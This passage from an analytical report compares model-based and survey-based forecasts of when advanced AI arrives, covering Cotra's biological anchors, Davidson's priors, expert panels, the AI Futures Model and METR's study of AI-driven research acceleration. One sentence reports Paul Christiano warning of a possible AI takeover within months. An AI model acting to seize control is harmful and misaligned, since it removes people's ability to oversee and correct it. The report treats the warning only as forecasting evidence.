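The early tail depends on how much probability the modeller puts on compute requirements just above what developers can already afford, and on how fast effective compute is growing now. Doubling the probability on the lowest two powers of ten of required compute raises the chance of arrival within three years from about 10% to about 20%, but brings the 90% date forward by less than a year. The late tail depends on the probability of very large requirements, on when spending levels off, and on the chance that compute alone is not enough. These factors make little difference to the next few years, so whether the investment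 boom lasts five years or ten barely affects the early tail, even if it matters a lot for the median.

The passage of time alone also changes the forecast. If developers pass a level of effective compute without reaching the milestone, the modeller has to remove the part of the requirement distribution up to that level and scale up the rest. In the example, five years without success removes 17.5% of the distribution, and each remaining power of ten then has about a 6% probability.

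### Cotra's anchors, and forecasts from base rates

Cotra's biological anchors report based its distribution for the computation needed to train advanced AI on biological quantities. These were the computation in one human lifetime, the computation in all of evolution, and the number of parameters in the human brain or genome. For some of these anchors Cotra also guessed an "effective horizon", roughly how much thinking the AI must do for each step of its training. The low end of the lifetime anchor is 10^24 operations and the high end of the evolution anchor is 10^52. Most of the early tail therefore depends on the assumption that training an AI might take little more computation than a child's brain performs while growing up, and the late tail depends largely on the assumption that it might take roughly as much as evolution did.

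According to Epoch AI's table, the report gives transformative AI an 8% chance of arriving by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability rises by about 2 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050, but by only 0.6 a year in the second half of the century. The curve in the invented example flattens in the same way. In a 2022 update, Cotra used a less demanding definition of transformative AI and raised the chance that scaling up existing methods would be enough. The figures rose to 15% by 2030, 60% by 2050 and 97% by 2100. The early tail, meaning arrival by 2030, roughly doubled, while the chance of arrival after 2100 or never fell from 22% to 3%.

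Other modellers distrust this kind of detailed reasoning and start from how often comparable things happen, which forecasters call an outside view. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" treats AI research as a run of attempts that have all failed so far. It generalises a rule by the mathematician Laplace, who held that after n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(n + 2). That rule gives the very first attempt even odds, which is absurd for AI. If the first attempt instead has a chance of 1/k, the simplest generalisation gives 1/(n + k) for the next attempt, and the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts is

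m / (n + m + k − 1).

If each calendar year since 1956, when AI research got its name, counts as one attempt, there had been 64 failures by 2020. Laplace's original rule (k = 2) then gives a 20% chance of success within sixteen years. An illustrative first-year chance of 1/300 (k = 300) lowers that to 4%. The cumulative probability rises slowly because each year of failure lowers the estimate for the next. With k = 300, it does not reach one half until 363 years after 2020. Davidson's full version also considers counting researcher-years instead of calendar years, which makes attempts more frequent as the field grows. Epoch AI lists the full version's results as 6% by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100.

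Two more outside views gave similarly late dates. One extrapolates the number of discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM (an influential neural-network design) linearly from 1945, and uses a guess at what fraction of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made. The other, on "phase transitions", builds on the economist Robin Hanson's work on past shifts to faster economic growth. It estimates how many more times the economy must double before the next shift, and how likely AI is to cause it.

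One model of whole brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into software, puts its arrival at the date when the last of four ingredients becomes available: enough computing power, enough money, good enough brain scans and enough neuroscience. An early date requires all four to be early, and the model gives only a 1% chance of arrival by 2030 but 88% by 2100. Epoch AI noted that the model treats the ingredients as independent, although progress in one would probably speed up others. That assumption thins the early tail, just as treating ice sheets as independent thins the upper tail of sea-level rise. If each ingredient has a 30% chance of arriving by some date, the chance of having all four is 0.8% if they are independent and as much as 30% if they move together.

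### Ten forecasts from 2022

Epoch AI's early 2023 review compared five model-based forecasts with five judgment-based ones. The judgment-based forecasts were those of Metaculus, Samotsvety and Karnofsky, Cotra's update, and a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies trends in AI. Each forecast's weight is the average of the ratings Epoch AI's staff gave it.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Weight |
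|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model-based** | | | | | |
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | 3% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| Count of discoveries | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| Weighted average | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 | |
| **Judgment-based** | | | | | |
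| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Cotra's update | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| 2022 researcher survey | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| Weighted average | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 | |

The models' probabilities of advanced AI by 2050 ranged from 8% to 47%. That spread of 39 points was wider than the 30-point gap between the models' average of 27% and the other group's average of 57%. Biological anchors received half of the weight among the models, and no other model gave more than 25%. Epoch AI warned that the combined model forecast was sensitive to the weights and even more so to the method of averaging.

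In the early tail, however, the two groups did not overlap: the highest model figure for 2030 was 8% and the lowest judgment was 12%. The gap between their averages is also wider than the table suggests. The table gives the models a weighted average of 8%, but none of the five figures is above 8%, so the average could be that high only if all the weight were on the largest. Epoch AI's published weights give about 6%, which makes the average judgment closer to four times the model average than three times. The discrepancy probably comes from the smooth curves that Epoch AI fitted to some of the forecasts.

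Biological anchors, the leading compute-based model, and the 2022 researcher survey gave similar forecasts. Biological anchors put the chance of advanced AI at 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, the survey put it at 40% and 74%, and their medians were seven years apart. Most of the gap between the models and the judgments therefore came from other forecasts. The models' average was late because of the outside views. The judgments' average was early because Samotsvety and Metaculus, which gave much earlier forecasts than the surveyed researchers, together had 63% of the weight, while the survey had only 8%.

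The milestones also differed. Samotsvety's eight forecasters gave dates for an AI that could pass an adversarial Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it apart from a human in the top 5% who can consult experts. The brain-emulation model does not directly cover other routes to AI, and Epoch AI suggested treating the model's date as an upper bound in case those routes prove very slow.

### What surveyed experts expect

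The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's eighth survey wave, in April and May 2026, used an unusually concrete definition of AGI. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Under this definition, experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and a median year of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, who gave the same 80% chance and a median year of 2047.

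Survey respondents have slowly raised their estimates of AI's impact. The same wave repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. The experts gave level 10 a probability of 11%.

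The next two waves focused on other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) focused on the dangers of AI, and the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* focused on its benefits. For many of the risk questions, the organisers specified how fast AI would progress and asked how dangerous that world would be. This is a sensible way to study risk, but it leaves open how likely each pace is.

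Other surveys have asked far more AI researchers less detailed questions. The 2022 survey went to 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, and 738 replied. Epoch AI pointed out that researchers who expect fast progress may be keener to respond. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues got answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their main milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming that science continues without major disruption, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of reaching it by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the median had moved 13 years earlier in a single year.

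The 2047 median is for when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers also gave dates for the full automation of all occupations, and the median there was 2116, although machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combined the two questions into a single curve, after finding that other writers had reported the task date far more often than the occupation date. Anyone who measures the gap between AI researchers and a model therefore has to say which question they used, because the choice moves the survey's median by 69 years.

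### What the 2026 extrapolations give

The AI Futures Model also compares a requirement with a trend in effective compute, but it bases the requirement on what AI systems can already do instead of on biology. It extrapolates measures such as coding uplift to a level that would count as an automated coder. Because these systems already do a good deal of a programmer's work, the remaining gap is much smaller than the one between 10^24 and 10^52 operations.

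In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published updated, adjusted forecasts for the automated coder. They roughly agreed about the early tail but differed by decades about the late one. Their 10% dates were January 2027 for Kokotajlo and Halstead and June 2027 for Lifland, while their 90% dates were April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070. The forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier editions were unclear about this, because their supplementary materials implied an allowance for slowdowns such as government intervention, but the AI Futures Project admitted that some of its authors had assumed there would be none.

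Between January and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project. By August, their medians were November 2027 and January 2030. Since the previous year's forecast, new evidence had moved Lifland's 90% date from 2085 to 2070, but his 10% date had hardly changed from mid-2027. The small change in the 10% date is partly unavoidable, since a date only a year away has little room to move.

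METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. It found that the combined benchmark score of Anthropic's models had been rising by about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from 15 before, a 1.9-fold acceleration (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR then guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the historical pace of 1 gives roughly the 1.7-fold AI-driven pace that Lifland and colleagues used.

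Each step is uncertain. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, its estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. If AI still accounted for 80% of the acceleration, the AI-driven pace would be between about 1.1 and 2.5. A pace of 1.1 would remove most of the reason for the new forecast. METR called the 80% a guess, and Anthropic had most of the supporting evidence removed from the public version because it might help competitors speed up their own research. Readers outside the two organisations can check the benchmark trend but not the share attributed to AI.

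In November Lifland and colleagues turned from the automated coder to the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They tried several simple methods:

- Extending the recent rise in AI systems' research judgment along a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty in the inputs.
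- Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it had automated gave late 2027.
- Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028.
- A toy model by Tom Davidson implied a date sometime in 2027, if improvements in software alone can set off runaway progress.

They also kept only the runs of the full AI Futures Model in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. These runs gave a median of February 2027. Requiring the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 as well made the forecast slower, because it implied less rapid growth between the two dates.

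Judgments also changed after the METR study. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%, and thought it would be surprising but not shocking if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also complained that many people were only now updating their views, when the labs' own statements had justified doing so months before. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. These judgments are much closer to the extrapolations than to the expert panel.

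### The current forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Milestone | Early end | Median | Late end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher survey, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 10% by 2027 | 2047 | not given |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agree that a commercial AI outperforms strong professionals at nearly all desk work, at no more than five times the cost | 25% by 2039, if before 2100 | 2050, if before 2100 | 20% after 2100 or never |
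| Same, superforecasters | Same | not given | 2047, if before 2100 | 20% after 2100 or never |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated coder: the leading company would give up its human software engineers before its AI | 10% by January 2027 | November 2027 | 90% by April 2030 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Same | 10% by January 2027 | January 2029 | 90% by January 2050 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Same | 10% by June 2027 | January 2030 | 90% by October 2070 |
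| METR's simpler model, 2026 | AI automates 99% of AI research and development | not given | about 2032 | not given |
| Lifland and colleagues, simple extrapolations, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: preferable to the best human team without AI | not given | July 2027 to mid-2028 | not given |
| Same, filtered AI Futures Model | Same | not given | February 2027 | not given |
| Same, authors' own views | AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | not given | not given |
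| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | somewhat under 50% in 2027 | not given | not given |

No survey in the table asked about the same event as any of the extrapolations, so any single number for the gap is rough. The closest match is between the panel's AGI and the November extrapolation's AI that beats top experts at all cognitive work. The panel's figures imply about a 20% chance by 2039, after including its doubts that AGI will arrive this century, while the November extrapolation gives 35–65% before 2028. If such an AI took ten years to become commercially available, cheap enough and widely recognised, the 35–65% range would apply to 2038 and still be roughly two to three times the panel's figure. Bringing it down to the panel's level would also require even odds of a deliberate slowdown lasting through most of the 2030s. Both assumptions are possible, but together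 they are a lot to assume.

The panel answered half a year before the METR study, so it lacked that information, which explains part of the gap. But in April 2026, when the panel began answering, Lifland's median for the automated coder was already mid-2030 and Kokotajlo's was mid-2028. An automated coder is an easier milestone than the panel's AGI, but that probably doesn't explain a twenty-year difference, and both forecasters expected the harder milestones to follow fairly soon afterwards.

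### Which side has the fatter dangerous tail?

In 2022, judgment-based forecasts of AI gave the dangerous outcome, arrival by 2030, about four times the probability that the models did, the same direction of disagreement as for sea level. All five judgment-based forecasts were higher than all five models. Four years later, the broad surveys give early arrival less probability than the models do. The expert panel has a much thinner early tail than the newest extrapolations and a much fatter late tail, with 20% on "after 2100 or never".

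The change comes more from which forecasters and models each group included than from any general tendency of experts or models. Three of the five models in 2022 were outside views, while the prominent extrapolations of 2026 are all inside views built on measured capabilities. An outside view would still give a very low chance of arrival soon. For example, the simplest version of Davidson's rule, with 70 failures since 1956 and a first-year chance of 1/300, gives about 0.5% for the next two years. The 2022 average of judgment-based forecasts relied heavily on forecasters who followed AI closely, and such forecasters are again among the most bullish in 2026. If we compare only broad surveys with inside-view models, the gap between medians has grown from seven years in 2022 to around twenty.

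The surveys' medians also moved, but less than the models' did. The researcher surveys gave a median of about 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, and the 2026 panel gave about 2050, counting only worlds in which AGI arrives this century. Over the same period, the best-known inside-view models went from a median of 2052 to dates between 2027 and 2032, for somewhat easier milestones.

In both sea-level and AI forecasting, extreme model results tend to come from a self-reinforcing process. For sea level in 2300, the one model with collapsing ice cliffs gave far higher totals than the others. In AI, better systems speed up the research that produces still better systems, and the model that includes this feedback gives February 2027, while a straight-line extrapolation gives July or September. However, the ice-cliff model was one of many ice-sheet models from separate groups, whereas most of the 2026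 AI extrapolations come from a single small team, whose November dates depend heavily on one METR study. Their agreement on 2027 is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent modellers would be.

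## Why do the two kinds of forecast disagree?

Some of the gap between surveys and models disappears once both concern the same event. Much of the rest comes from different assumptions about how much computing power advanced AI would need and how strongly AI speeds up its own development. Survey organisers seldom ask about either directly. Differences in wording can look like differences in belief, so separating the two takes some care.

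### Forecasts of different events

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting global catastrophes and related developments. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports their answers to two closing survey questions about AI by 2070. Superforecasters gave a 13% chance to AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or change the economy as profoundly. They gave 3.75% to "transformative AI", defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. Experts gave 25% to AGI and 16% to transformative AI. The definition alone changed the superforecasters' answer by a factor of about 3.5, so comparing their 3.75% with a model's date for human-level AI greatly exaggerates the disagreement.

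Conditions matter too. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no slowdown, whereas survey respondents usually have to allow for regulation, wars and recessions themselves. If s is the chance of a slowdown long enough to push arrival past year t, then

P(by t) = (1 − s) × P(by t if nothing slows development).

A conditional forecast of 50% becomes 35% if s is 30%. To bring it down to 10%, s would have to be 80%. Conditioning therefore explains a moderate gap more easily than a fivefold one. It should also matter least for the earliest dates, since a slowdown takes time to begin and then to have an effect.

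In a pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the probability that AI progress, measured in effective compute, would run at three times its 2018–2024 pace for some two-year period before 2029. The median expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. The organisers then asked both groups to suppose that AI systems had beaten human researchers at open-ended research projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Most of the original gap was apparently about whether AI would get that good, since the two groups gave similar forecasts when they assumed it had.

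A second gap remained on four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' median probabilities were all below 0.5%, and the experts' were all above 18%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when asked to suppose a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but their forecasts did not converge. Part of the difference may come from how they interpreted the scenario, since the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on that. The medians are also fragile because there were 18 participants, some of whom differed by several orders of magnitude.

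The expert panel's 2025 survey had a less obvious mismatch. Respondents read slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, then forecast what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, pick each as the best match for what had happened. The average forecast for "rapid" was 23%, which the organisers first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. They corrected the wording after readers objected, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, includes a note of the correction.

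A forecast vote share can be far from the probability the forecaster gives to the outcome. Suppose one panellist thinks rapid progress is 10% likely, expects 80% of colleagues to choose "rapid" if it happens, and expects 17% to choose it even if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 17%, or about 23%. Another panellist, who thinks rapid progress is 25% likely and expects 92% of colleagues to choose "rapid" if it happens and nobody to choose it otherwise, would also forecast 23%. The question had the advantage that someone can count the votes in 2030, whereas nobody can objectively score "progress was rapid". But we can't tell from the answers what chance the experts gave to rapid progress, and some respondents probably answered the simpler question of how likely it was.

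### Wording and fitted curves

The 2023 survey of AI researchers shows how much the format of a question can affect the answers. The organisers asked half the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half how likely the milestone was within 10, 20 and 40 (or 50) years. Tom Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts includes the raw answers, and the table gives their medians for the two broadest milestones.

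| Milestone | Respondents asked for dates | Respondents asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

For tasks, the researchers who gave dates reached a 50% chance within 20 years, and those who gave probabilities reached it within 40. The early tail varies even more. Counting from 2023, the median researcher's date for a 10% chance is 2028, 2033, 2063 or 2073, depending on the milestone's wording and the question's format. Someone could therefore cite researchers for or against a fast model by choosing which date to quote.

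Nobody knows which version of the question best captures what the researchers believe. Someone asked for the dates by which an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening may assume that it will happen, and someone asked about the next ten years may naturally answer zero. The gap between the task and occupation answers is harder to explain. Perhaps people think of narrow chores when they read "task" and of a surgeon's whole job when they read "occupation".

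Adamczewski's single curve for all the versions reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. The usual curve for tasks alone reaches 20% in 2031, seventeen years earlier. Some of that difference comes from taking the median of the researchers' probabilities instead of the mean, and Adamczewski had "very low" confidence that this was an improvement. The researchers also disagreed widely, with the middle half giving probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048.

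Fitting curves to these answers also distorts the tails. The original team fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers to get a whole distribution. A gamma curve has two parameters, so it can match two points exactly but usually not a third. The team also chose the fit by squared error in probability, which counts a five-point miss near 99% the same as one near 50%. Curves that could not match all three answers tended to fit two well and miss the third badly, and in the worst fits the missed point was always the 10% or the 90% one. One researcher had given a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years. The fitted curve gave 99.98%, which turned a one-in-ten chance of a later date into one in five thousand.

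The same thing can happen at the early end. Someone who gave the median answers for occupations would have said 10% within 40 years, 50% within 70 and 90% within 100. A gamma curve through the last two points gives only 4% within 40 years and about 0.02% within 20. When asked directly about 20 years, the median researcher gave 2%, a hundred times as much.

These errors largely cancel out in a big survey. Adamczewski switched to flexible curves that pass through all three points and found that the combined forecast hardly moved. The errors matter when an assessor combines only a handful of forecasts or reads the tail of one person's curve, such as the early tail of the curve Epoch AI fitted to Karnofsky's forecast.

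### Inputs that contradict conclusions

The tournament also made it possible to test directly whether forecasters accept what follows from their own numbers. In May 2023 Epoch AI released its Direct Approach model, which works like Cotra's but estimates the required computation from scaling laws, the regular patterns in how AI systems improve as developers train them with more computation. The tournament had asked about some of the same inputs, which Hadshar lists. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put the participants' answers into the model and kept Epoch AI's settings for everything else.

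| Input | Epoch AI's default | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, in powers of ten a year | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |

The midpoints for cost and algorithms, taken on a log scale, together imply that effective compute grows by a factor of about 4.3 a year on Epoch AI's figures, 1.5 on the superforecasters' and 1.7 on the experts', before allowing for cheaper hardware. The slower growth moved the model's median date for transformative AI from 2036 to 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs and to 2052 with the experts'.

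Those dates were still far earlier than the participants themselves expected.

| Chance by 2070 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Model with Epoch AI's inputs | 76% | 76% |
| Model with the group's own inputs | 53% | 65% |
| AGI, asked directly | 13% | 25% |
| Transformative AI (growth above 15%), asked directly | 3.75% | 16% |

The superforecasters' slower growth inputs account for 23 of the 72 points between the first row and the last. Another 9 come from the difference between AGI and explosive economic growth. The remaining 40 points, between 53% and 13%, come from something the tournament did not ask about. For the experts, the growth inputs explain 11 of 60 points, and 40 are again unexplained.

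One possible explanation is that people do not see what their own inputs imply. Most of us are bad at compounding growth over fifty years, and a person can hold sensible views about training costs and AI in 2070 without connecting them. The participants' other answers support this. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of at least one half, yet 38% agreed that AGI would arrive by the end of 2072. Among experts the figures were 36% and 61%. The experts' median probability of growth above 15% was 16% by 2070 but only 10% by 2100. A later deadline cannot make the event less likely, and a median cannot fall unless someone's answer does, so if the same people answered both questions, some of them contradicted themselves.

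The other reading is that the participants rightly doubted the model. Judging by their comments during the tournament, Hadshar thought they would probably have rejected its assumptions. The model's early dates depend heavily on Epoch AI's estimate of how much computation transformative AI requires, and the tournament had no question about that. Epoch AI also said that the model's output was not its authors' overall view. A superforecaster who gave the model a 7% chance of being roughly right, and saw no other route to explosive growth by 2070, would arrive at 0.07 × 53% = 3.7%, almost exactly what the group said. The equivalent figure for experts is 25%.

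So the superforecasters' answer is coherent only if they had very strong doubts about scaling. Some of them may have had those doubts, but the contradictions elsewhere suggest that others had not derived their answers from any underlying view. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives reasons both for and against trusting the group. The participants had time to think and incentives to be accurate, and superforecasters have excellent records on short-range political and economic questions. But there is little evidence that their skill carries over to technical subjects, distant dates or unprecedented events.

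The test is limited because only 14 to 19 experts answered the relevant questions, and because the tournament closed in October 2022, before some of the research behind Epoch AI's inputs existed. But these limits give little reason to trust the direct answers more. If the participants' growth inputs were too low, better inputs would have made the model's dates earlier and widened the gap. The test is mainly useful for showing where the disagreement lies. Before averaging 53% with 3.75%, an assessor should ask the forecasters how much computation they think would be enough, and how likely it is that no amount would be enough.

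### What the models leave out

Most of the processes missing from ice-sheet models would raise sea levels further. AI models omit some factors that would bring advanced AI sooner and others that would delay it, so an assessor cannot assume that the true early tail is fatter than the modelled one.

The most obvious factor that compute models omit is deployment. They estimate when a developer could train a system of the required ability. Companies then have to build it into their work, and regulators may restrict it, so the estimate will be too early for any milestone that requires widespread use. The tournament gives a rough idea of how much forecasters think this matters. Dividing their probability of explosive growth by their probability of AGI suggests that superforecasters saw about a 30% chance that explosive growth would follow AGI by 2070, and experts about a 60% chance.

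Limited data may also slow AI progress. Some tournament teams argued in 2022 that a shortage of text would keep training runs small. The AI Futures Model assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Lifland guessed in 2026 that modelling data properly would lengthen its timelines a little.

The supply of chips will also eventually limit AI developers, who have been increasing their computing power faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together used probably less than half of the world's AI computing power. In an invented example, the leading labs hold 40% of the total and triple their computing power every year while the world's doubles. Their share grows by half each year and would reach 100% in a little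 over two years. From then on, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply. A model that extends the labs' recent growth indefinitely will therefore give dates that are too early, though mostly in the middle and late parts of the distribution, because the limit would not affect the next year or two.

New methods can have the opposite effect and make progress faster than a model predicts. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful answers) to work through a problem before replying. A model that assumed the earlier rate would continue would have predicted too little progress from then on. Modellers can't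 include a method that nobody has invented yet, but they can allow for the rate of progress to change.

Of the factors that models omit, feedback from AI doing AI research has the greatest effect on the early tail. Compute models in the style of Cotra's mostly treat algorithmic progress as an outside trend, so they miss any acceleration that AI causes. Models that include the feedback need an estimate of its strength, and the evidence is contested. METR had attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that the share is below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more computing power for experiments, which causes part of the acceleration.

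The formula that Tadepalli borrowed from Ryan Greenblatt makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour and compute both rise 1.9-fold, so does progress, which matches METR's estimate of the acceleration. The rise in labour alone would have increased progress about 1.42-fold (1.9^0.55), and that 0.42 is 47% of the total increase of 0.9. On this account, AI was speeding up progress about 1.4-fold, well below the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used to filter their model. The overall acceleration is the same either way, but if much of it depended on buying more chips, it will be harder to sustain when chips run short, and a runaway in 2027 is less likely.

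Some algorithmic improvements help only in large training runs, so part of what looks like software progress depends on growing computation and would be missing if AI researchers had to improve the software on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepted that this weakens the feedback but guessed that the effect is small, given how companies probably measure their progress, and called on them to publish the data that would settle it. Until they do, modellers have to judge the strength of the feedback, and outsiders cannot check that judgment.

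### Wrong inputs

A forecasting model can also have the right structure but the wrong numbers. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that outside estimates of the computation used to train the company's Claude models had typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish added that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms.

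An earlier warning that the estimates might be too high came in March 2025, when Willison (2025) quoted a writer whom Anthropic had told that its Sonnet 3.7 model did not count as a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The estimates stayed high anyway. In the replies to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov said he had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 series. After Anthropic's statement, he roughly halved his estimate of the hardware involved. He also pointed out that the unit is ambiguous because chips can do many more operations a second in low-precision arithmetic than in higher precision, so two people can count the same training run differently without either making a mistake.

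The effect of correcting a compute estimate depends on how the modeller uses it. Suppose a modeller takes the required computation as fixed, sets today's effective compute from the public estimates, and then learns that the true figure is a third as large. The starting point drops by about 0.5 powers of ten, which moves the forecast about eight months later at a growth rate of 0.7 powers of ten a year. But the AI systems are as capable as before the correction, so if developers used less computation than outsiders thought, their algorithms must have been better. A modeller who carries the correction through has to raise the estimate of algorithmic progress. That points to earlier dates, particularly in a model where AI research speeds up algorithmic progress, and makes the forecast less sensitive to funding running out.

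Anthropic's statement covers only one developer, and McCandlish thought that Anthropic trained its models more efficiently than others did. Nesov noted that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Computation is also a less reliable measure of capability than it was. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argued that an operation spent on reasoning training can add far more capability than one spent on the initial training on text, so a single total can hide large differences between models. Agreement among several models is less reassuring when they start from the same public estimates, because an error in those estimates will affect them all.

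### Checks to run before averaging

Averaging makes sense only for forecasts of the same event that differ because their authors believe different things. An assessor can look for other explanations first:

1. Write out each milestone in full, including any requirement about cost, commercial sale or economic effect. If the milestones differ, convert one forecast with a stated adjustment or keep them apart.
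2. Put both forecasts on the same condition. If one assumes no slowdown, ask the other forecasters for the same, or state a value for s.
3. Read the question that respondents actually saw. Where the organisers used several wordings, carry the whole range of answers forward.
4. Mark which percentiles the forecaster stated and which come from somebody's fitted curve. Don't compare tails that nobody stated.
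5. Check when each forecaster stopped taking in evidence.
6. Run the judges' own inputs through the model. If a large gap remains, ask them about the inputs they were never asked for, starting with how much computation would be enough.
7. List what the model leaves out and which way each omission pushes, then rerun it with the least certain inputs moved in both directions.
8. Find out whether the respondents relied on the model, and whether several models share an input.

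## How accurate has each kind of forecast been?

Nobody can score a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive until it arrives or the date passes. But forecasters have made smaller predictions, about test results, company revenue and the length of task an AI can handle, and many of those can now be checked. For sea level, the models have a thirty-year record, but the 2018 elicitation of ice-sheet experts can't be scored yet because its earliest date was 2050.

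### The 2022 tournament

The broadest test of judgment so far comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants gave answers about AI in 2070 that fitted badly with their own inputs. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 169 participants on those questions, and the institute summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave in 2022 to four AI results that then happened.

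| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

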